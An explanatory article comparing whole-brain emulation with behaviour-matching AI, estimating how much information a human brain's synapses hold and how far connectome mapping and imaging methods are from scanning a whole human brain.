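# Whole-Brain Emulation and Human-Level AI: The Data Each Requires

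## What is the difference between copying a mind and matching its abilities?

Whole-brain emulation, which science fiction usually calls uploading, is a proposed technology that would reproduce a brain's behaviour in a computer model by reproducing the internal workings that cause it. Nobody has done this for a human brain. Machine learning is another route to human-level performance. Engineers train programs on text, recordings and tasks with checkable results, without needing to measure anybody's brain. Either route could produce a program that talks and works like a person, but the two need different data because they copy different things.

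### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

Neurons are the cells that carry most of a brain's signals. Each has a cell body, branches called dendrites that take signals in, and a fibre called the axon that carries a signal away. One neuron passes a signal to another at a junction called a synapse. The first neuron releases chemicals called neurotransmitters, which bind to receptors on the second neuron and open channels in its membrane. Charged atoms move through these channels and change the voltage inside the cell. If the change passes a threshold, the second neuron fires a spike (also called an action potential), an electrical pulse that runs down its axon and releases neurotransmitter at the next synapses.

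Synapses change with use. Some patterns of activity lead a neuron to add receptors at a synapse, which strengthens it for a long time; others lead the neuron to remove receptors, which weakens the synapse. Neurons also grow new synapses and prune old ones. These changes, called plasticity, shape learning and memory.

Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?* gives the usual count for a human brain, about 86 billion neurons with trillions of connections. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces the neuron count to a study of four male brains and calculates that a sample that small can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A study of five older women's brains suggests 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the gap. Most estimates about brain emulation aim only for the right order of magnitude, so 86 billion is accurate enough for them.

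A connectome is a map of every neuron in a nervous system and every synapse between them. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers published the first version of its connectome in 1986.

### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. Someone who wants to play an old console game on a laptop can install an emulator, a program that reproduces the console's processor, memory and controls, and use it to run the original game code. The emulator reproduces everything the game depends on, which doesn't include the voltages inside the console's chips. The player therefore gets the whole game, including hidden levels and bugs that the emulator's author never saw. A programmer could instead watch the game for a few hours and write a new program that looks and plays the same. It might fool a casual player, but it would get the hidden levels right only by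 luck.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, drew the same line for brains. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causes of those results. They also gave a formal version. A system has a state x, which changes at each step by a rule f that takes in the current state and some input I:

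x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

The system's output depends on its state: O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it produces the same outputs within some tolerance when given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first if F is also the same as the first system's rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

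Taken strictly, this definition would exclude brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between a copy and the original can grow until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard. Brains work despite being noisy, so a model whose errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise would be practically indistinguishable from one way the original might have behaved. An emulation of a person would have to stay within the range of what that person might do, without predicting exactly what they will do.

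*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 2008 distinction and specifies that an emulation reproduces the causes "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail. A level 1 model contains only high-level modules, as in classic AI, while a level 4 model contains individual spiking neurons. Level 5 adds the ion channels and currents inside each neuron, level 6 the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules, and level 7 proteins and gene expression. Level 11 is quantum mechanics. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants put the necessary detail at levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two suspected that early emulations would need parts of levels 8 and 9.

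All of these answers assume what physicists call scale separation, meaning that at some level a short summary can stand in for everything finer. Lasers have this property, so a physicist can predict how the light in a laser builds up and decays without following each atom. Turbulent fluids lack it, so the calculation has to include the small eddies. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if brains turn out to lack scale separation too.

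By these definitions, a language model is at most a simulation of a person. The terminology is not settled, even within one author's work. Schons calls language models successful "brain simulation models" in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, but writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that they are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. In the Allen Institute's *how far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), Schons again calls them brain simulators, "in a sense". All three texts make the same underlying claim, that these programs match some human behaviour without reproducing the machinery behind it. "Behaviour-matching AI" is a less ambiguous name for them.

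"Digital twin" is another loose term. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), a team at Stanford University plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The scans will measure blood flow and oxygen, along with magnetic signals from the brain. These measurements combine the activity of huge numbers of neurons. A model that learned to predict them could be very useful to neuroscientists, but it would simulate brain signals rather than emulate the brain neuron by neuron.

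### Three goals and their tests

Behaviour-matching AI is meant to produce human-level outputs, however the program works internally. A generic emulation would work like a typical human brain without reproducing any particular person. A personal emulation would preserve one individual's memories, skills and character. Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria help show what achieving each of these three goals would mean.

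| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of one brain |
| 2. Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, so that each object in the brain has a counterpart in the model |
| 3. Functional brain emulation | Basic brain-like activity, such as waking or deep-sleep states |
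| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full range of typical human behaviour and learning |
| 5. Individual emulation | Activity closer to the original brain's than to any other brain's, with most memories and skills intact |
| 6a. Social role-fit | The ability to fill a social role, such as a job |
| 6b. Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c. Personal identity | Being a continuation of the original person |

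A generic emulation has to meet criterion 4, and a personal emulation has to meet criterion 5. Criterion 5 requires the emulation to resemble the original person more than it resembles anyone else, but a rather poor copy could do that. It also requires most of the person's memories and skills, which is more demanding, though Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many count as "most". For an animal, they suggest the everyday test that someone who knows it should be able to recognise it.

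Behaviour-matching AI skips criteria 1 to 5 and targets the job test in 6a. A program that does everything an accountant does passes that test, even if nothing in it resembles a neuron. The most demanding form of 6a is a personalised Turing test, which also tests only outputs. A copy passes if people who know the original person well cannot tell its replies from that person's. A language model trained on a person's diary might pass some versions of this test, though Zanichelli and colleagues use that case to illustrate a simulation that lacks the memories behind the text.

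Whether an emulation would behave as the person did is a separate question from whether it would be conscious or be the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom include consciousness and identity in their list and then set them aside. In their view, no item up to 6a needs strong metaphysical assumptions, whereas 6b assumes that different physical materials can produce the same mental state. An emulation could not settle the matter by giving its own opinion. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, one respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving this way would keep expressing enthusiasm simply because it was faithful. Some supporters of emulation hold that each copy immediately becomes a distinct person, whose deletion would be a death.

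Criteria 3 to 6a concern what a model does. Zanichelli and colleagues add a standard for what it contains, called a "minimal brain emulation", and grade models on seven dimensions, from pure simulation up to this minimum. Among the terms they use, neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that adjust how neurons respond. A compartment model divides each neuron into connected pieces, while a simpler "point neuron" model treats the whole cell as one unit.

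| Dimension | Pure simulation | One step short | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or artificial | Detailed statistical rules or a partial connectome | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Coverage | A small circuit | Roughly the whole brain | Roughly the whole body |
| Cell types | One | Some subclasses of neuron | Diverse, possibly including cells other than neurons |
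| Plasticity | None | Synapses that change with spike timing | Full, including growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuron model | None | Point neurons | Compartments |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Timing | None, or very coarse | Fine enough for spikes | Microseconds or faster |

A model that met every requirement in the last column could still be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate question, which researchers answer by comparing the model's predictions with a real brain. They count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. They found no existing model that scores highly on every dimension.

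The minimum is also stricter than the 2007 workshop's consensus. It requires compartment models, which belong to level 5, so a network of simple spiking neurons at level 4 would fail however well it behaved. That is hard to reconcile with another position in the 2025 work, that only experiments can show which biological details are essential. The table is best read as an informed guess about which details will matter. Schons has already relaxed parts of it in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, where milliseconds are fast enough and a virtual body is acceptable.

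### What researchers would have to measure

Building an emulation involves three tasks. First, researchers map the brain's structure, normally by preserving a dead brain, cutting it into extremely thin slices, imaging the slices and tracing every neuron through the images. Second, they record activity in living brains, using electrodes or microscopes that pick up light from active neurons, to learn how and when the cells respond. Third, they write a model with equations for the neurons and synapses, and adjust the unknown numbers until the model reproduces the recordings. They then test it on recordings they held back, or by connecting it to a simulated body.

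The 2008 roadmap divided the work differently, into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and running the result. Recording from living brains was not one of its main headings. Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, took part in the workshop. He later said in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that the roadmap dealt almost entirely with structure and neglected system identification, which means working out what a component does from its input and output signals. Zanichelli and colleagues now list recording as one of three core capabilities, so the field seems to have moved towards Koene's view.

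The three tasks produce two kinds of data, shared and personal, and the difficulty of a personal emulation depends largely on the difference between them. Shared data hold for the whole species, and researchers can collect them once, from many individuals. They probably include how a certain type of receptor responds to dopamine and the plasticity rules by which activity changes a synapse. Personal data have to come from the person being emulated, and they describe which of that person's neurons connect, where, and how strongly. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the parts list is mostly shared data and the complete scan is personal.

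Nobody knows exactly which data must come from the person being copied and which can come from other brains. If the strength of a synapse follows reliably from its size and visible molecules, researchers can learn the rule from other brains and apply it to a scan of the person's brain, even one taken after death. If no such rule exists, they may have to measure the person's synapses at work while the person is alive. Koene describes the first approach as drawing on libraries of correlations between structure and function, and how good those libraries can get is an open question.

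A generic emulation needs wiring that works but doesn't have to match any particular individual's, so researchers can fill gaps in one brain's data with measurements from another. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic because each model will almost certainly have to combine data from many organisms. For a personal emulation, measurements from other brains help only with what brains have in common. Researchers might learn the plasticity rules very well from a thousand more donated brains and still not know which synapses hold a particular person's memory of a childhood home.

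## How much information does one brain hold?

One way to estimate the personal data in an emulation is to calculate the size of the file needed to list every synapse in one brain. Information theory measures this size in bits. One bit records the answer to one yes-or-no question, and picking one item out of N equally likely ones takes log2(N) bits, because each answer can halve the list. Eight bits make a byte. The estimate below covers the wiring and the synaptic strengths at a single moment. It leaves out the plasticity rules and the equations for how neurons fire, which are probably shared data.

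### Listing every synapse

Suppose the file has one entry per neuron, and each entry lists the neurons that this neuron sends signals to. The entry already identifies the sender, so each synapse needs only the number of the receiving neuron. With 86 billion neurons to choose from, that takes

log2(8.6 × 10^10) ≈ 36.3 bits.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, uses a figure of 170 trillion synapses, or about 2,000 per neuron. If each synapse's strength takes another 4.7 bits, the total is

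1.7 × 10^14 × (36.3 + 4.7) ≈ 7 × 10^15 bits.

That is about 0.87 petabytes, or 870,000 gigabytes, which would fit on a few dozen large hard drives.

The number of synapses is the least certain input. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) cites estimates from 10^13 to 10^15. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) arrives at six petabytes, mainly because it assumes about 10,000 synapses per neuron instead of 2,000.

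The file's size also depends on its format. A grid with a row and a column for every neuron would be far bigger than a list of connections. *Cellular computation and cognition* puts such a grid at 10^20 bits for the cortex alone, nearly all of them zeros that mark missing connections. Even the list contains some redundancy, because the order of a neuron's 2,000 targets carries no information. Removing that redundancy saves about 9.5 bits per synapse and reduces the total to roughly 0.67 petabytes.

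### How precisely synapses store their strength

The figure of 4.7 bits comes from a natural experiment in rat brains. Many synapses sit on spines, small bulges on a dendrite, and a spine with a larger head usually has a stronger synapse. Occasionally one axon makes two synapses onto the same dendrite. Both synapses have then had the same history of activity on each side, so if activity sets their strength, they should be equally strong. Any difference in the size of their spine heads indicates how imprecisely activity sets that strength.

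In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) looked for such pairs in the hippocampus, which helps form new memories. They reconstructed a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of tissue containing 287 complete spines, and added pairs from two more rats for a total of 17 pairs. Within a pair, the volumes of the two spine heads had a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of only 0.083. When one axon contacted two different dendrites, the figure was 0.39, and the spines were no more alike than random ones.

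Head volumes ranged over a factor of 60. The team then calculated how many distinguishable sizes would fit into that range, counting two neighbouring sizes as distinguishable if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69% of the time:

N = ln(60) / ln(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

The 1.015 is the number of standard deviations on either side of the mean that covers 69% of a bell curve. Storing one of 26 sizes takes log2(26), or about 4.7 bits. The 69% threshold is a convention from research on perception, and a stricter threshold of 76% would give 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

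In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same block without a detection threshold. They sorted the spine heads by size into bins as wide as the typical mismatch within a pair, which produced 24 bins. Each synapse could store 4.59 bits if all sizes were equally common, but they aren't, which lowers the figure to 4.1 bits. The standard error on the number of bins is 5.4, partly because only ten pairs determined the bin width.

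Other methods give lower numbers. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* covers several mammals and finds 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine, with 2.7 to 2.8 for spine volume in the rat hippocampus. It attributes the gap to differences in how the studies estimate information. The figure may also change with experience. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* applies the Shannon method to another part of the rat hippocampus and reports that capacity grew after stimulation that strengthens synapses.

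This disagreement hardly affects the file's size. Using 2 bits instead of 4.7 would shrink it by about 7%, because most of the data identifies targets.

### Local wiring and molecular detail

Most connections between neurons are local, so a file can store them in fewer bits than if every neuron in the brain were an equally likely target. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* assumes that a typical synapse links neurons within a population of about a million, so 20 bits are enough to identify the partner.

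Knowing the paths of the branches would save much more. *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex* gives typical figures for a patch of cortex with about 100,000 neurons. Each neuron's branches pass close enough to connect with about half of the others, but it connects with only a tenth of the others overall, so one possible connection in five is real. Given a map of the branches, the file only has to record a yes or no for each possible connection. These answers average 0.72 bits each, or 3.6 bits per real connection, and adding 4.7 bits for strength gives 8.3. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* cites earlier work that put wiring and strength together at 5 to 10 bits per synapse, so the two calculations agree fairly well. Extending either calculation to the whole brain is a guess, and the map of the branches would take up additional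 space.

Molecular detail would raise the total. Electron microscopy shows a synapse's shape but reveals little about its neurotransmitter, its receptor types or the ion channels nearby, and Zanichelli and colleagues point out that these affect the synapse's strength. Some extra measurements would add little information, though. Bartol and colleagues found that a spine's head volume closely tracks both the area of its synapse and the number of neurotransmitter packets ready for release on the other side, so any one of these roughly predicts the others. The width of the spine's neck had little to do with head volume but matched closely within pairs, which suggests that activity sets it separately and that it may store extra information.

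The essay on LessWrong allows about 100 bits per synapse to record the synapse's partner, strength, type and position on the dendrite. Schons has suggested that accurate models may also need hundreds of molecular measurements. These would make up most of the total if every synapse needed its own set, but would barely affect it if they were needed only once per neuron. The essay allows 1,000 bits per neuron, which adds about 1%.

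| What the file records for each synapse | Bits per synapse | Total for 170 trillion synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Which possible contacts are real, given the branches, plus strength | 8 | 0.2 petabytes |
| A target among a million neurons, plus strength | 25 | 0.5 petabytes |
| A target among all neurons, plus strength | 41 | 0.9 petabytes |
| Partner, strength, type and position | 100 | 2 petabytes |
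| A target among all neurons, strength and 10 molecular values of 8 bits | 121 | 2.6 petabytes |
| A target among all neurons, strength and 300 molecular values of 8 bits | 2,441 | 52 petabytes |

Compressing the data makes the file smaller but doesn't make the brain easier to measure. Researchers still have to examine every possible connection to find the fifth that exist, and the raw images would take up around a million times as much space as the finished list of connections.

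### What the genome can specify

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits, so the whole sequence comes to about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. If the genome encoded only the targets of synapses, at 36 bits each, it could hold about 170 million of them, or about one in a million of the brain's synapses.

Genes must therefore build brains through general rules, such as which types of cell tend to connect in which layers. A short rule can generate a vast number of connections. In their 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2005 simulation with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses that ran on 27 processors. Its creator, Eugene Izhikevich, saved memory by having the program regenerate connections when it needed them instead of storing them. Sandberg and Bostrom considered this poorly suited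 to emulation. A rule can regenerate only the wiring it produced, and a person's wiring also depends on their experiences.

The genome thus limits how much information about the wiring a person can inherit, but it doesn't directly limit how many synapses inherited rules can determine. If those rules determined every connection, the wiring would contain less than a gigabyte of information, however many synapses there were. Any detail of the wiring that the rules don't determine must come from experience or from chance events during development.

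### What people remember

In 1986, Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, based his estimate on how much people learn rather than on synapses. According to Merkle, he analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took tests minutes to days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory counted. Landauer often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material, which removed the effect of good guessing. He divided the information retained by the time spent studying.

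The rate was close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. At that rate, someone awake 16 hours a day for 70 years would take in about 3 × 10^9 bits, or a few hundred megabytes. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) report in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* that Landauer's various methods all gave estimates on the order of 10^9 bits.

Turning test scores into bits requires a model of memory. *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* explains that, for pictures, Landauer assumed the brain gives each one a random code of fixed length, and that people make mistakes when two pictures share a code. The error rate then shows how long the codes must be. In a later experiment with adults, this method gave 13.8 bits per picture. That is enough to recognise a photograph among others, but it may not capture everything the viewer remembers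 about it. Merkle notes that Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle. After a critique, Landauer stressed the narrower reading of his estimate in the title of his reply, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

Mollica and Piantadosi similarly estimated that an adult English speaker's knowledge of the language amounts to about 12.5 million bits. Word meanings account for 12 million bits (40,000 words at 300 bits each), and grammar for only about 700 bits. Their estimates range widely, from 0.8 million to 41 million bits, because there is no agreed way to measure the information in a word's meaning.

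### Why the estimates differ

Landauer's figure is millions of times smaller than the petabyte estimate, but the two don't contradict each other. They measure different things.

Capacity is how much a set of synapses could store, given how many distinguishable states each one has, as with the 4.7 bits from Bartol and colleagues. The stored state is the current arrangement of one brain's synapses, which the petabyte file describes. Usable memory is what the person can recall, which Landauer tried to measure. The same comparisons sometimes include a fourth quantity, John von Neumann's early figure of 10^20 bits. He counted all the impulses in a brain over a lifetime, rather than the information it stores.

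Usable memory is smaller than capacity partly because a brain cannot read its own synapses one by one, a point that *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* makes about theoretical limits on storage. An ideal observer who could inspect every synapse could reach those limits, but a real network has to recover a memory through the firing of its neurons, and overlapping memories interfere with one another. Storing a memory redundantly, across many synapses, makes it more reliable but uses up more of them. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* divides its raw figure by ten to allow for redundancy, though that factor is only a plausible guess.

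Researchers are still working out how to calculate how much information a network's connections store. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) notes that no general framework existed and proposes one for simple model networks that recall stored patterns. It calculates how much one synapse, a pair, or a larger group reveals about those patterns. Nobody has made this calculation for a human brain.

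Landauer's billion bits may be all that a person could report from memory, but that small number doesn't make emulation easier. Until researchers know how synapses encode those bits, they have to record the synapses. Similarly, the image of a scanned page might take up a megabyte and its text only three kilobytes, but someone who cannot read the script has to copy the whole image to be sure of keeping the text.

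### How much is specific to one person

Small animals offer the most direct evidence. Researchers can match each of the roundworm's 302 neurons to its counterpart in another worm. Witvliet and colleagues (2021), in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, mapped the brains of eight genetically identical worms of different ages. All eight had the same overall layout, but their connections differed enough to make each brain partly unique. Those differences must have come from experience or chance rather than genes.

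*Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that strong connections in fruit flies were largely the same from one animal to another. The number of synapses in a connection varied much more, and also varied between the two sides of a single brain. Both sides have the same genes and nearly the same history, so part of this variation is probably developmental noise, which a copy of a fly might not need to reproduce.

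The share of information specific to the individual is probably larger in human brains than in worms. Nobody can match individual neurons across two people's brains, as researchers can with worms, and people have far more to learn. The table above gives a rough idea of the size of this share. General knowledge of how neurons connect might reduce the information needed from 41 bits per synapse to about 8. That would leave roughly 0.2 petabytes, plus the paths of the branches, that only a scan of the person's brain could supply. Genetic differences that affect how a person's synapses change are also specific to the individual, but sequencing the genome would capture them in under a gigabyte.

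Some of those 0.2 petabytes will be noise, as in the fly, and some will hold the person's memories and skills. If researchers could tell the two apart, they could replace the noise with typical values and might need to preserve far less.

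## Can the wiring of a human brain be mapped?

Researchers have mapped the wiring of whole worm and fly brains, but they have imaged less than a millionth of a human brain in the same detail. The methods also work on human tissue, and no known physical law prevents researchers from applying them to a whole human brain after death. The difficulty is scale. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain, and a human brain would require over a thousand times more imaging and error-checking.

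### From a brain to a wiring diagram

Mapping starts with chemical fixation. Researchers usually pump a fixative through the animal's blood vessels, which locks proteins in place and stops the tissue from decaying. Fixed tissue may not keep everything that memories depend on.

They then cut the tissue into sections a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Thicker sections would blur the wiring. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, which presents a 2026 map of a female fruit fly's nervous system, describes branches less than 200 nanometres across and synaptic gaps of 10 to 20 nanometres. The fly's brain and nerve cord together are less than a millimetre long, yet the team cut them into 7,010 sections.

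Next, software aligns the images into a three-dimensional block and traces each neuron through it. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes the mistakes this software makes. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, so every synapse beyond the break disappears from that neuron's list of connections. A merge error joins two unrelated neurons, which mixes up their connections.

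Human proofreaders have to find and correct these errors. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* describes how 29 proofreaders worked through a male fly's nervous system over three years. They first attached stray cell bodies to their axons, then split the major false merges.

Slicing rules out scanning a living person. A scanner for living brains would have to resolve details of about 15 nanometres throughout 1.2 litres of tissue, and existing methods fall far short. Magnetic resonance imaging can distinguish points about 100,000 nanometres apart, and its signal weakens as the imaged spots get smaller. Two-photon microscopes, which make molecules glow with pulses of infrared light, resolve about 1,000 nanometres, but only to a depth of about a millimetre, because tissue scatters light. Special light microscopes can capture much finer detail in living tissue, but Tavakoli, Lyudchik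 and colleagues (2025) report in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* that such images have not been accurate enough for tracing circuits synapse by synapse.

Fixed tissue avoids these limits because it doesn't move or need a blood supply, and researchers can spend years imaging it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore think that mapping a mammal's wiring is difficult but doesn't face the fundamental limits that recording all of its neurons at once seems to face.

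### What researchers have mapped so far

| Tissue | Neurons | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | About ten complete maps |
| Fruit fly larva, brain | 3,000 | Complete (2023) |
| Adult female fly, brain | 139,255 | Complete (2024) |
| Adult female fly, brain and nerve cord | About 160,000 | Published in 2026, with many synapses still unassigned |
| Adult male fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | Complete (2026) |
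| Larval zebrafish, brain | About 140,000 | Draft, with proofreading under way |
| Mouse cortex, 1 mm³ | About 120,000 | Imaged and traced by software, partly proofread |
| Human cortex, about 1 mm³ | About 16,000 | Imaged and traced by software, barely proofread |

The first worm connectome took 16 years of manual work. The male fly has over 500 times as many neurons, and mapping its central nervous system took 44 person-years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that helped lead the project. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* says the fly connectome was the largest brain map when it came out in September 2026.

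Sources disagree about whether the zebrafish connectome is complete. Google Research's *Open datasets* describes it as the first complete connectome of a vertebrate and says the draft was finished in 2026. But *Fish Fire&Wire*, from Janelia, a partner in the same project, describes the work as not yet complete. Annotators are still proofreading it, an effort of about 35 person-years, and the team releases periodic snapshots to other laboratories. The zebrafish connectome is still a draft by the standard of the preprint on the male fly, which reserves the word "finished" for connectomes in which people have proofread and annotated all the neurons.

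The mouse sample comes from the visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports 1,046,656 proofreading edits to the reconstruction as of September 2024. Some neurons are far more complete than others, partly because scientists corrected the cells that mattered for their studies.

The human sample contains about 150 million synapses, and its data take up 1.4 petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully proofread only 104 of its neurons. They also give two figures for the sample's share of the whole brain, 0.00007% in one place and 0.000001% in another. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the calculation is

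1 / 1,200,000 ≈ 0.00008%.

The first figure is about right, and the second is roughly 80 times too low.

A published connectome can still be missing many synapses. The map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord took about 38.6 person-years of proofreading by 155 people. The synapse-detection software found 78% of the real synapses, and 87% of its detections were correct. Of the detected synapses, 74% could be linked to an identified cell on the sending side, but only 23% could be linked to one on the receiving side. Only 18% had an identified cell on both sides.

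The map is still very useful for biology. Its connections between cell types agree well with those in earlier fly maps, and researchers have already built models on such maps. An emulation of a particular person would need a more complete map, because researchers couldn't use other people's brains to fill in the missing partners of four-fifths of the synapses.

### How much larger a human brain is

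A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. The difference in volume is even larger, and volume determines how long the imaging takes. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* gives the volume of the female fly's neuropil, the tissue that contains the branches and synapses, as 0.0188 cubic millimetres. The human brain is about 60 million times that volume.

The mouse is a better starting point, since its brain has about 500 cubic millimetres of tissue broadly similar to ours. At a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction, each cubic millimetre contains 10^15 voxels (three-dimensional pixels). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images would take up about 1 exabyte (a billion gigabytes) for a mouse brain and 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2,000 to 2,800 exabytes) for a human brain. Scaling up from the existing human sample, at 1.4 petabytes per cubic millimetre,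 gives a similar figure of about 1.7 zettabytes for the whole human brain.

The fastest electron microscopes use many beams at once and sustain 100 to 200 million voxels per second. At the higher speed, imaging a human brain would take one machine

(1.2 × 10^21 voxels) / (2 × 10^8 voxels per second) = 6 × 10^12 seconds ≈ 190,000 years.

A project with 19,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in ten years. By the same calculation, a mouse brain would take 80 microscope-years, or four years with 20 microscopes. The mouse figure is projected from the speed of the machines, because nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain at this resolution. Breakdowns, damaged sections and repeat scans would add time.

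The largest current effort, described by Schons, is a programme that the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023 to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. The programme also aims to build the infrastructure for a complete map of the mouse brain by 2033.

### Swelling the tissue

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses. These microscopes normally blur together points closer than 200 to 300 nanometres. If the tissue swells 16-fold in every direction, two points 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, which is far enough for the microscope to distinguish them.

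Tavakoli and colleagues turned this into LICONN, a method for tracing dense brain tissue. They preserved mouse brains, sliced them and chemically anchored the proteins to a gel that absorbs water. Heat and chemicals then loosened the tissue so it could swell about fourfold with the gel. After this first expansion, they could add antibodies that mark particular proteins. A second swelling gel brought the total expansion to about 16-fold, and a dye that sticks to all proteins made the cells visible.

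The resulting images had an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. To measure how reliably people could trace neurons in them, the team used mice in which a few neurons made a fluorescent protein. Two people traced 37 stretches of axon, totalling 0.88 millimetres, without seeing the fluorescence, then compared their tracings. They took a wrong turn on only one stretch. In a similar test, they correctly identified 259 of 289 dendritic spines, or 90%. These are good results for light microscopy, although a single error is too few to establish an error rate. If about one error per millimetre is typical, tracing an axon 10 centimetres long would produce about a hundred errors.

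LICONN can also show molecules that electron microscopy misses, because antibodies in expanded tissue can mark specific proteins at the synapses researchers are tracing.

LICONN is currently slow. The team imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope running all year would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres, and a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Existing light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once, collect voxels about 56 times faster, but so far their images are too coarse for tracing dense wiring. If they could match LICONN's resolution at that speed, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years.

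| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | 500 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
| Raw images | About 1 exabyte | 2–2.8 zettabytes |
| Electron microscopy | 80 microscope-years | 190,000 microscope-years |
| LICONN at its measured speed | About 400 microscope-years | About 900,000 microscope-years |
| LICONN with optics 56 times faster | About 7 microscope-years | About 16,000 microscope-years |

X-ray microscopes may offer another route, since they can image much thicker pieces of tissue. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, X-ray teams have imaged whole brains in enough detail to see cells, and others have resolved synapses under special laboratory conditions. No X-ray team has yet resolved synapses across a whole brain.

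### Reducing the proofreading

Mouse neurons are much larger and more branched than fly neurons. Schons estimates that proofreading a mouse neuron takes 40 hours or more, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron. At 40 hours each, proofreading the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take about 1.4 million person-years.

PATHFINDER, a tracing system from Google, reduces this work by testing whether a proposed neuron has a realistic shape. It first finds fragments of neurons, then tries different ways to join them and scores each result with a neural network trained on reconstructions that people had checked. On axons in a block of mouse cortex, it made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier software. Its developers calculated that this would make proofreading a whole mouse brain up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates.

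Schons gives PATHFINDER's rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. This seems to be the amount of tissue one person can proofread with its help, rather than the speed of the software. At that rate, a mouse brain would take about 3,700 person-years. A rough check using Januszewski and Rieger's results gives a similar total. They trained PATHFINDER partly on artificial neuron shapes, which reduced its errors by 4.4%, and they estimated that this would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. If the work is proportional to the number of errors, the total is about 157 / 0.044, or 3,600 person-years.

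At the same rate, a human brain would take about 9 million person-years of work. PATHFINDER may make a mouse connectome affordable, but a human one would need software that also removes nearly all of the remaining work.

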